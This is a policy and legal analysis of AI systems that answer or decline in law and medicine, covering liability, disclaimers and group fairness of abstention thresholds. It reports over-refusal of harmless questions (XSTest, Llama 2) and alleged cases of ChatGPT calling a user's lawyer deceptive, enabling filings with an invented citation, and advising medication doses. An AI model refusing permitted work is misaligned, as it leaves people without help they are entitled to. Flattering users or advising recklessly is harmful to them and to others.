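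In New York, a ban on legal advice from nonlawyers can reach even free help with a one-page form. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to give free help with the checkbox form people use to respond when a debt collector sues them. A federal judge protected the program on free speech grounds in 2022, but an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2025. Saunders, in *Setback for Justice Advocates in Upsolve Litigation*, writes that people who couldn't afford a lawyer would lose the advice.

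In March 2026, a second judge dismissed the case. Bloomberg Government's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026) reports his finding that the state has a substantial interest in protecting people from incompetent or unethical representation. Upsolve has appealed. Shapiro's *Amicus Brief* supports the appeal and objects that the court ruled without any evidence on whether the volunteers' advice hurts anyone. Whether it does seems the right question to ask about advice on a one-page form. Both the volunteers' error rate and the share of people who lose by default because they never reply can be measured.

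### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

A chatbot that will draft a court filing for anyone is now testing the same bans. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over help that ChatGPT allegedly gave Graciela Dela Torre, who had claimed disability benefits.

Dela Torre settled with the insurer in January 2024 and gave up any further claim. The court dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she couldn't bring it again. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her she couldn't. She allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her, and ChatGPT allegedly answered that he had. She dismissed him and used the chatbot to try to reopen the case.

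ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, citing the complaint, lists 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case. When the judge refused to reopen it, the litigant started another. Kalish puts the total at more than 60 filings, which included a citation to a case that doesn't exist. Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its losses and $10 million in punitive damages.

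Nippon Life's complaint (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising law without a license, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement and helping her abuse the court process. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026), and that users are responsible for misuse. It also argues that a program that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require.

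Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and monitors its use. It has also cited OpenAI's report on a security incident, which described AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and willing to go to extreme lengths to reach it. Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT for widening access to justice while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are less contradictory than Kalish suggests, because a self-help book also widens access to justice without practising law, though ChatGPT, unlike a book, can read a client's letters and tell her that her lawyer is deceiving her.

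The case was still pending in October 2026. A win for OpenAI might not settle much, because Nippon Life sued under an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals. A 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services seems to apply more directly, but Nippon Life didn't rely on it.

#### Whether silence would have helped

If the allegations are true, either a refusal to assess the lawyer's honesty or a correct answer would probably have helped. Under the clerks' rule, ChatGPT could have explained what "with prejudice" means, which would have supported what the lawyer had already told her.

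Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) calls this a design failure and argues for a fixed boundary between legal information and legal practice, however accurate the system is. A fixed boundary is easy to explain and doesn't depend on the model detecting its own errors. But it would also block correct advice, for example to a tenant who has a good defence and three days left to file it.

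The case also shows that a chatbot's wrong answers can burden people other than the user. Dela Torre chose to use ChatGPT. Nippon Life had no part in that choice, but it paid lawyers to respond to the filings, and the court had to read them. A user deciding how much to trust a chatbot has little reason to consider either burden.

### What OpenAI's policy changed

In late 2025, users spread the news that ChatGPT had stopped giving medical and legal advice. The source was a line in OpenAI's *Usage policies* that bars the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice," unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

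OpenAI's policy update of October 29, 2025 did not change how ChatGPT responds to medical and legal questions. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* quotes Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, who wrote that the policy's line on such advice was not new and that "model behavior remains unchanged". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that OpenAI's change log describes the update as a move to one set of policies for all its products.

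Whether the rule was new matters in the Chicago case. Nippon Life says OpenAI's terms didn't prohibit such use before that date. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* describes an archived copy from March 2025 with the same restriction. Both could be right if the older restriction covered only some of OpenAI's products, which would fit the change log.

The line in ChatGPT's terms limits what users may do with the service but doesn't tell the model to abstain. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for AI companies to shift liability to their users. A person who asks ChatGPT about a rash can therefore get a detailed answer, even though the terms may not allow the question. If the answer is wrong, the company can cite the terms.

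The products have since moved further towards personal answers. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare. Both let people connect their medical records, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. Access to records should improve the answers, since a chatbot that knows about a kidney problem can warn against a painkiller, but it also makes it harder to argue that the answers are general information.

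### Disclaimers, therapy laws and needless refusals

Chatbots also warn people less than they used to. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave successive models medical questions and checked whether the replies included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model isn't a doctor. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025. For replies about medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1%.

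That is a large change, but its effect on patients is uncertain because the study measured whether disclaimers appeared, not whether anyone acted on them. A disclaimer on every answer doesn't show which answers are doubtful, and people soon learn to skip it. A warning that appears only when the model is unsure would be more useful.

Some states have instead restricted the use of AI in therapy. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there can use AI for paperwork but can't let it make treatment decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. Nevada passed a similar restriction that year. Utah took a milder approach and requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

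The Illinois ban applies regardless of how good the software is. That makes sense if regulators can't tell good software from bad, or if even a rare failure with a suicidal user is unacceptable. But the law doesn't provide a therapist for people who lose access to the chatbot. Someone on a waiting list may turn to a general chatbot that never calls itself a therapist and may have fewer safeguards than the banned product.

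Researchers have measured needless refusal mostly on subjects other than law. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) has 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of them outright. That model is long out of date, and the questions weren't about professional advice. A similar test for legal chatbots could use Greacen's nine questions. A chatbot that won't define "interrogatory" is refusing needlessly, whether or not it predicts verdicts.

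### Who loses more from silence

The case for declining is that bad advice can do serious damage and users often can't recognize it. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). New York legislators have considered a bill that would let users sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals (*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*).

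The case for answering is that many people have no other adviser. Greacen cites a 2017 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, in which only 14% of people on low incomes got the legal help they needed. To apply the earlier formula, suppose a tenant facing eviction loses 100 from a wrong answer, 5 from seeing a lawyer and 60 from getting no help. If 14% of the tenants whom a chatbot turns away find a lawyer, the average loss from declining is about 52, so the chatbot should answer unless its chance of error is above 52%. Where 95% of tenants have a lawyer, the average loss is about 8 and the limit is 8%.

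But a tenant with a lawyer also has someone to catch the chatbot's mistakes. If the lawyer catches four in five, that tenant's average loss from a wrong answer is only 20, and the limit rises from 8% to 39%. People without an adviser lose more both when a chatbot declines to answer and when it answers wrongly, so their disadvantage doesn't by itself show that it should answer them more freely.

The result depends most on the harm to a tenant who gets no help, which was set at 60. If people usually find the answer on a court website after a chatbot turns them away, the harm might be 10, and the limit for tenants without lawyers would fall to about 9%. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. But there is very little evidence on what people do after a chatbot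 refuses to help them, or what happens to them.

A court could test fairly cheaply whether tenants do better with a referral or a plain explanation of their options. It could randomly assign tenants who ask its chatbot a borderline question to one response or the other, then check its own records to see who filed a reply on time and who kept their home.

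## Who is liable when a system answers and when it stays silent

If a chatbot declines to answer a tenant's question, the tenant probably has no claim against the company behind it, whereas a wrong answer might give them grounds to sue. A hospital patient is better protected because the hospital already owes them a duty of care. But in both settings, the law deals with wrong answers more readily than with missing ones, which affects where developers and deployers set their thresholds for declining to answer.

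No court seems to have ruled yet on harm from an AI system that declined to answer. Judges would have to apply older rules, mainly those on negligence and defective products.

### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence case, an injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the harm by doing so. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the English standard for doctors. A doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts isn't negligent, unless the practice has no logical basis.

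Product liability doesn't depend on fault. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) makes a manufacturer pay for death, injury and some damage to property or data if its product lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Software counts as a product, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. A hospital that builds a system for its own use can also count as one.

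Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Software already on sale therefore stays under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. If a system abstains and the patient loses a day's pay travelling to a second appointment, the patient has no claim unless they also suffered an injury or other covered damage. The directive doesn't cover discrimination either, though other laws do. A developer can therefore leave patients with many of the ordinary losses that result when its system abstains, without owing them anything.

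### Why the law is slower to punish silence

English and American courts don't usually make a bystander pay for failing to help a stranger. One reason is that a duty to help restricts a person's freedom more than a duty not to cause harm. Another, which Lord Hoffmann gave in the English case *Stovin v Wise* (1996), is that dozens of people may have been able to help, and it is hard to say why one of them should pay.

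It is also harder to prove what would have happened if somebody had acted. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a cancer diagnosis and cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The patient lost his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. If a system's abstentions did the same to 100 patients, about 17 more of them would die within ten years, and under this rule none could get damages for the lost chance. Some US states do allow such claims.

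The position changes once somebody takes on a task. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under it, a person who undertakes a protective service is liable if their carelessness increases the danger or causes harm because somebody relied on the service. This can apply even when the service is for one party, such as a hospital, but protects another, such as its patients.

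In the English case *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an ambulance service accepted a call for a woman having an asthma attack but took about 40 minutes to reach her, and she suffered brain damage. If the service had admitted how long it would take, her doctor would have had her driven to hospital. The Court of Appeal held the service liable. By accepting the call, it had led others to stop looking for another way to get her to hospital, so it had to arrive in reasonable time or warn them. A screening programme that takes a patient's scan is in a similar position.

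Berz argues that a doctor's failure to use AI isn't an "omission" like a bystander's failure to help, because the doctor is already treating the patient and a court would judge the care as a whole. The law's reluctance to impose liability for silence therefore protects the provider of a general chatbot much more than it protects a hospital.

### One patient and four outcomes

Suppose a patient with headaches has a scan that shows a small brain tumour. The hospital uses licensed software that reports "tumour" or "no tumour" and abstains when its confidence is low. The tumour goes untreated, and the patient is left disabled. The table shows how exposed to liability each party is likely to be, using English law for negligence and the EU directive for product liability, although no single court would apply both.

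| What happened | Doctor | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, which the doctor followed | Low if the tool was endorsed and nothing contradicted it | Moderate | Moderate, if the patient can show a defect |
| Abstention, then the doctor missed the tumour | Moderate | Moderate to high | Low |
| Abstention, with nobody available | Low | High | Low |
| Abstention that nobody was told about | Low to moderate | High | High |

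#### The system is wrong and the doctor follows it

Berz considers almost this case. A doctor who relies on the tool is normally acting reasonably if it has been recommended by a body such as NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments. The doctor could still be negligent for using it outside its intended purpose, or for ignoring symptoms that pointed to a tumour. The hospital pays for its employees' negligence, and may be at fault itself if it bought an unapproved tool or ignored known failures.

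A single missed tumour doesn't prove that the software was defective, because even good tools miss some. But under the directive, if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the patient has to show only that one is likely. Courts must also presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose required evidence.

The licence may say that a doctor must check every result. That term can determine how the hospital and developer split any damages, but it doesn't bind the patient. The directive bars contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability, and England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their own negligence.

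#### The system abstains and the doctor makes a mistake

This looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and a miss alone isn't negligence. The notice of abstention could count against the radiologist, because it was a warning that the scan was difficult, and a careful radiologist might have asked a colleague. It could also help the radiologist, as evidence that the tumour was hard to see. No court has decided which argument is stronger.

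The hospital would be directly at fault if it sent declined cases to somebody with too little time or experience. The developer has the best defence, since its software flagged that it might be wrong. That defence weakens if the deferral notice misleads people, as may have happened in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, where clinicians missed more treatments when the model deferred than when they had no AI. If a court found the product defective because of the notice, the radiologist's mistake wouldn't reduce what the developer owed, and the patient could claim the whole sum from either of them.

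Hiding a prediction creates another risk. If the software recorded a 60% chance of a tumour but hid the figure, the patient can argue that the hospital held information that would have prompted a second look. Showing the prediction with a warning avoids that argument, but a radiologist who disagrees with the prediction may later have to explain why.

A hospital negotiating an indemnity for wrong answers, like the cover that comes with IDx-DR, should ask whether it extends to declined cases.

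#### The system abstains and nobody is available

If the scan waits unread for three months, no doctor has made a decision, so the main claim is against the hospital. Hospitals have to run a reasonable system as well as employ competent staff. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1989), a mother waited more than an hour for a specialist between the births of her twins, partly because the hospital was split between two sites. The second twin was born with severe disabilities, and the court held the hospital liable for its poor arrangements.

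A hospital that knows its software declines 20% of scans can't claim that it didn't expect a queue of unread scans. It might argue that it lacked the money to read them sooner, and judges are reluctant to tell hospitals how to spend their budgets, but telling a patient that nobody has read the scan costs very little. The patient still has to prove that an earlier reading would have helped. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a casualty doctor wrongly sent away a man who had swallowed arsenic, but the hospital wasn't liable because he would have died even with treatment.

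The developer faces little risk of liability here, because under the directive a product's safety matters rather than its fitness for use. Software that abstains too often may be a bad purchase without being defective. The licence may also require the hospital to provide a reader, which would help the developer pass any claim back to the hospital.

A referral slip strengthens the hospital's position, since the hospital can say the patient chose not to go. That argument is less convincing where the hospital knows most patients don't go, as in Monrovia.

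#### The system abstains without telling anyone

A doctor may assume a scan is clear if the screen looks the same after the system abstains as it does after a normal result. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had breached its duty by giving him misleading information. A blank screen that staff take for an all-clear could be similarly misleading.

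The doctor has a good defence if nobody explained what a blank screen meant, but a hospital that switched off the notice has a poor one. The claim against the developer is also strongest here, because courts applying the directive must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. Software that stops checking without alerting the user is like a smoke alarm with a flat battery and no warning light. Disclosing this in the manual wouldn't be enough, since warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

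The patient may struggle to discover that the software abstained. Berz notes that the EU's AI Act obliges deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and that English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records it should have kept. A tumour may go unnoticed for years, so a hospital would be wise to keep its records of abstentions much longer than six months.

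### Whether deferral turns clinicians into "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues warn in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* that clinicians may be blamed for AI recommendations they can't properly understand or control. In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the BMJ, Toro-Tobon (2026) argues against relying on clinicians to catch AI errors, since they already work at the limits of their time and attention. In the article's example, a doctor judges a thyroid nodule harmless, but the software rates it highly suspicious. The doctor can follow the software and risk treating the patient needlessly, or overrule it and face extra paperwork and a possible lawsuit.

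Both arguments mainly concern clinicians who check a system's answers. When the system defers, the clinician makes the decision and so has more control over what they may be blamed for. If the system had abstained in the thyroid example, the doctor would have had no recommendation to overrule.

Deferral can still increase a clinician's exposure to liability by changing the workload. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans a year and gets 40 wrong: 16 of the 800 easy ones and 24 of the 200 hard ones. If software reads the easy scans and defers the hard ones, the radiologist makes only 24 errors a year. But a hospital is unlikely to employ someone full-time to read 200 scans. If it gives one radiologist the hard scans from five such workloads, that person reads 1,000 scans and makes 120 errors, three times as many as before. Most of these errors won't be negligent, but each can lead to a complaint.

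Someone other than the clinician may pay the compensation. NHS employers pay for their staff's negligence, so a clinician there mostly bears the investigation, the threat to their career and the distress of having harmed someone. Lawton and colleagues also mention this distress.

The case for holding clinicians responsible is that they are often best placed to judge, because they can examine the patient, ask about symptoms and order another test. Berz wants responsibility to stay with a person who can give reasons for the decision. This case is persuasive when the clinician has the time and information to decide well, but much less so when the hospital allows three minutes and supplies the same blurred picture that the software could not interpret. The hospital controls those conditions, so it should be held responsible for them.

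#### Declining to follow a better machine

A doctor might also worry about being sued for overruling software that is more accurate than most doctors. Berz finds no general duty to follow such software in English law. Software that is more accurate than the average doctor may not be more accurate than a particular doctor treating a particular patient, and good average results can hide worse care for people with rare conditions. A duty could arise if regulators have approved the software, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave its answer. A doctor who departed from that answer would then need a reason based on evidence rather than unease.

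Berz expects doctors to engage most seriously with a validated system's high-confidence recommendations. It follows that doctors should have less to explain when they reject a low-confidence answer, and that they have no answer to reject when the system abstains. But a doctor who ignored an abstention notice might have to explain why they didn't investigate further.

Fear of liability could also keep doctors from consulting the software. *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, by Dai and Singh, presents a mathematical model of a doctor choosing between a standard and a non-standard treatment. In it, the doctor uses AI in easy cases, where it adds little, and may avoid it in harder ones, where it could help, partly because an ignored recommendation can become evidence in court. For some patients, the doctor can be less willing to use AI when it is more accurate. The model doesn't include abstention.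 If a tool abstained in the hardest cases, doctors would have fewer recommendations to contradict and might be more willing to consult it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### What jurors and prescribers think

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had found it.

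No version of the experiment included a system that abstained. Jurors might treat abstention like having no AI, or as a warning the radiologist should have heeded. Adding a version with abstention would show which. The jurors also read short descriptions online, without lawyers, expert witnesses or a discussion with other jurors.

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs. About 67% would not permit AI to prescribe unless it automatically passed cases to a clinician when its confidence was low. Even so, support for AI prescribing without a clinician's approval peaked at 24%, for low-risk refills in uncomplicated patients.

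The prescribers also rated, from 0 to 5, how responsible each of five parties was for a serious reaction caused by an AI-issued prescription. In all four scenarios, they gave organisations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) more responsibility on average than individuals. The gap was least clear when the AI had reported low confidence and escalated the case to a clinician. In the escalated cases, they rated clinicians' responsibility 0.16 points higher when the AI had reported low confidence than when it had reported high confidence.

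LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians will accept liability if they get a proper chance to decide under acknowledged uncertainty. This goes further than their results, because respondents were asked who was responsible for an imagined error, and the change of 0.16 on a six-point scale was very small. In both escalated scenarios, the clinician had agreed with the AI and recorded why. No scenario had a clinician decide alone after the AI declined to give a recommendation, which is what deferral usually involves. Most respondents also came from one university-linked hospital system.

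Only 5% of respondents thought AI companies should be mainly responsible for setting the confidence threshold, and about 60% preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a similar body. Several also objected to taking on risk without pay. One wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing liability by the cause of the uncertainty. If the case was truly ambiguous, the clinician who made the final decision would be responsible. If the model had seen too few similar cases, the developer would bear more of the blame. This division would encourage developers to find gaps in their data, but it relies on a distinction that models often can't make cleanly. It would also give developers a reason to label every abstention "ambiguous".

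### Rules on human oversight

Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 2026 amendments postponed these oversight duties but did not change them. They will apply from December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

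These duties will help more when a system answers wrongly than when it declines to answer. A hospital could appoint a well-trained supervisor for its scanning software and still have nobody free to read the scans it declines. The Act also doesn't give an injured patient a general right to compensation. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gap this left and the case for trying again.

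The European Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring back AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member in favour: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison fits a system that gives a dangerous answer, but a system that abstains is more like a charger that doesn't charge. New rules would need to define when abstaining counts as harm.

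In the United States, the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software clarifies which tools the agency regulates as medical devices. LaRocco and colleagues note that autonomous agents are regulated. The law exempts some tools for professionals if the professional can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. When a tool abstains, the professional has no recommendation to review, and the exemption doesn't ensure that they have time to decide without one. The guidance doesn't settle who pays when a patient is harmed.

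### Whether rules on chatbot advice reward silence

As it stood in March 2026, New York's bill S7263 would have barred chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that would count as unauthorised practice of a licensed profession if a person gave it, according to *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026). Whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot would be liable, but not a developer that merely licenses the technology to them. Users could sue for their actual losses and, if the violation was wilful, for legal costs. The law firm Dechert notes that telling users they are talking to an AI would be no defence.

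The bill isn't law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that the Senate amended it on May 26 and sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) lists it as still there.

The March version would encourage chatbot owners to refuse questions, because they could be sued for answering but not for refusing. The incentive would be weaker than under a flat ban with fines, since a user could sue only after a loss, and correct answers seldom cause one. But defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins. The line between information and professional practice is also unclear, and Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that courts would have to guess where it falls. A cautious owner would refuse anything near that line, as court clerks do.

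The original text also covered government bodies, so it could have applied to a court's own chatbot. If a charity put a licensed model on its website, the charity would have carried all the risk and the model's developer none. Charities are the deployers least able to pay for a lawsuit, and their users often have nobody else to ask.

In a lawsuit under California law, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began using ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. If those allegations are true, refusing to suggest doses would have been much safer.

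The legal theory still matters for other users. If OpenAI lost because the advice was careless, it could improve the advice. If it lost because it had no licence to advise, better advice wouldn't help, and refusing would be the only safe response. A rule based on careless advice is harder to apply, since a court has to decide what a careful chatbot would have said, but it allows a chatbot to give a correct answer to somebody who can't see a doctor.

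### Comparing the remedies

In the earlier example, the hospital bears all 100 units of an error's cost but only 1 of the 5 units that silence costs. Its limit for answering is therefore a 1% chance of error, although 5% would be best overall. The possible remedies change the hospital's limit in different ways.

Under shared liability, the developer would pay part of the damages. If it paid 80 of the 100 units, the hospital's limit would rise to 1/20, or 5%. The threshold would then be right, but patients would still bear 4 units of travel and delay for each declined case. The result also depends on who sets the threshold, because a developer that pays only for errors has a reason to set it too high.

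The EU directive helps injured patients by letting them recover full damages from any one of the liable parties, who then settle the split among themselves. Berz also mentions proportionate liability, in which each party pays according to its contribution to the harm. That may be fairer to a hospital that played a small part, but the patient has to pursue several defendants and loses the share of any that is bankrupt.

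Insurance makes it more likely that there is money to pay claims, but a patient harmed when the system lawfully declined to answer still gets nothing. Insurance also doesn't help where the company has validly disclaimed liability, a concern that *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raises about Utah's insured pilot. Flat premiums would weaken the hospital's reason to avoid errors, so an insurer could charge more to a hospital whose system gives many wrong answers or that leaves many declined cases unresolved.

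Berz suggests that no-fault compensation could be worth considering in defined areas where nobody can tell which party caused the harm. Such compensation can also cover harm from a system's silence, since New Zealand's accident compensation scheme can treat a failure to provide timely treatment as an injury. Taxpayers would bear the cost unless deployers paid into the fund according to their record.

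A duty to provide a fallback would take effect before the patient is harmed. A hospital would have to assign each declined case to a named person with a deadline, and tell the patient if it missed the deadline. If this made the hospital bear all 5 units of the cost of silence, its limit would be 5/100, or 5%, and the patient would get a decision. The duty would also simplify a later lawsuit, because the patient could point to a broken duty instead of arguing about omissions.

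The objection is that a small clinic might give up the software if it couldn't afford a specialist, leaving its patients without screening. The duty could depend on what the deployer can reasonably arrange. A city hospital might have to provide a reading within days, while a rural clinic might have to book the outside appointment and phone the patient who misses it.

A chatbot company can't supply a lawyer or doctor to every user it turns away, so its duty would have to be smaller. The duty could be to say plainly that it hasn't answered, mention any deadline the user has described, and give the phone number of a service that takes such cases.

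## Whether some groups are declined more often

A duty to provide a fallback would help everyone whose case a system declines, but those people may come mostly from a few groups. A hospital that looks only at its overall figures can miss this. The system may give one group more wrong answers than another, or decline more of that group's cases. When it declines, people in that group may also have a worse fallback, such as a longer journey to the specialist.

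The hospital has to measure errors, coverage and fallback separately for each group, because a good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another. If a system declines almost every patient over 80, it will make very few errors on them, and their selective risk will look excellent.

### How abstaining can widen a gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain the effect of abstention on groups with a number called the margin. It equals the model's confidence when the prediction is right, and minus the confidence when it is wrong. Confidence here starts at zero, when the model is completely unsure between two answers. With a threshold τ, the system gives a right answer when the margin is at least τ, gives a wrong answer when it is −τ or lower, and abstains in between. Accuracy on the answered cases is therefore:

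P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

Take three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 but different centres:

| Centre of the group's margins | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Abstaining helps the group in the top row most, so the gap between it and the middle group grows from 24 percentage points to 27. It lowers accuracy for the bottom group, because the low-confidence predictions that the threshold removes are right 44% of the time, while the confident ones it keeps are right only 32% of the time. If 90% of cases come from the top group and 10% from the bottom one, overall accuracy still rises from 80% to 91%.

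A model can be confidently wrong about a group because it has learned a shortcut. Doctors usually treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays may learn to rely on the tube. It may then classify a patient with fluid but no tube as healthy, with high confidence, when nobody may have diagnosed or treated that patient yet.

Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets where models were known to learn shortcuts. Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair colour and the shortcut was gender, accuracy for the worst-served group fell. On a set of sentence pairs, halving the share of pairs the model answered raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Results on the other three datasets were mixed.

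The researchers also compared the real systems with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across groups at random. The worst-served groups did worse under the real systems. Because the datasets had known shortcuts, these results can't show how common the problem is in ordinary products.

Abstaining helped every group when the researchers first trained the model to be about equally accurate for all of them. A developer should therefore try to make the model's accuracy similar across groups before choosing a threshold, although this training method needs a group label for every training case.

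### One threshold for two groups

Suppose a system reads scans from 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B. Its developer had fewer training scans from people like those in B. The system is confident about fewer of them, and is wrong more often at the same confidence:

| Confidence score | A: cases | A: errors | B: cases | B: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 500 | 5 | 300 | 9 |
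| 0.90 to 0.95 | 300 | 19 | 200 | 21 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 100 | 15 | 300 | 66 |
| Below 0.80 | 100 | 30 | 200 | 80 |

The hospital keeps A's threshold at 0.90 and considers three thresholds for B:

| Policy | B's threshold | Coverage, A and B | Selective risk, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.90 | 80% and 50% | 3% and 6% |
| Equal coverage | 0.80 | 80% and 80% | 3% and 12% |
| Equal selective risk | 0.95 | 80% and 30% | 3% and 3% |

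With one threshold, B gets fewer answers and a higher share of them are wrong. Equalising coverage gives B 300 more answers, but 66 of them are wrong. Equalising selective risk cuts B's wrong answers from 30 to 9 but leaves 700 patients without an answer. No threshold for B can match A on both measures, because B's risk-coverage curve lies above A's. The hospital could withhold A's answers at random until the groups matched, but that would harm A without helping B.

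The best threshold for B depends on its fallback. With the costs used earlier, where a wrong answer costs 100, silence costs 8 if 75% of referred patients attend and 15.2 if 30% do. These are the total costs for B's 1,000 patients:

| B's threshold | If 75% attend | If 30% attend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11,200 | 12,640 |
| 0.90 | 7,000 | 10,600 |
| 0.95 | 6,500 | 11,540 |

At 75% attendance, the policy with equal selective risk is best for group B. At 30%, group B is better off with more answers, even though more of them are wrong. Better attendance would help more than the choice of policy, cutting the lowest available cost from 10,600 to 6,500.

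A developer might instead look for a confidence score that gives every group the same coverage, meaning the share of cases the model answers. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, prove that this holds at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group. They tested image models on birds photographed against land or water. With one model's usual score, coverage for the worst-served group was 13.3 percentage points below the average. Switching to another score cut this shortfall to 4.2 points but raised the overall error rate by 2.3 points. On pictures of everyday things in six settings, the same switch barely changed the shortfall and raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 points.

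Adding random noise to a score also evens out coverage, because a purely random score would decline every group equally often. But noise makes the score worse at detecting errors. Sahoo and colleagues therefore checked whether a new score did better than added noise, and it didn't for that model on the everyday pictures. A buyer could ask for the same comparison from a supplier who advertises a "fair" score.

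### Repairs and the data they need

Schreuder and Chzhen's *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) describes a way to adjust a finished model without retraining it. The deployer chooses what share of each group the system will answer, such as 80% of both. The method then minimizes errors while keeping the share of answers that are "yes" equal across groups. Each group has its own band of scores on which the system abstains. The deployer needs to know everyone's group and have a sample of cases from each, but not the right answers to those cases, so the data are fairly cheap to collect.

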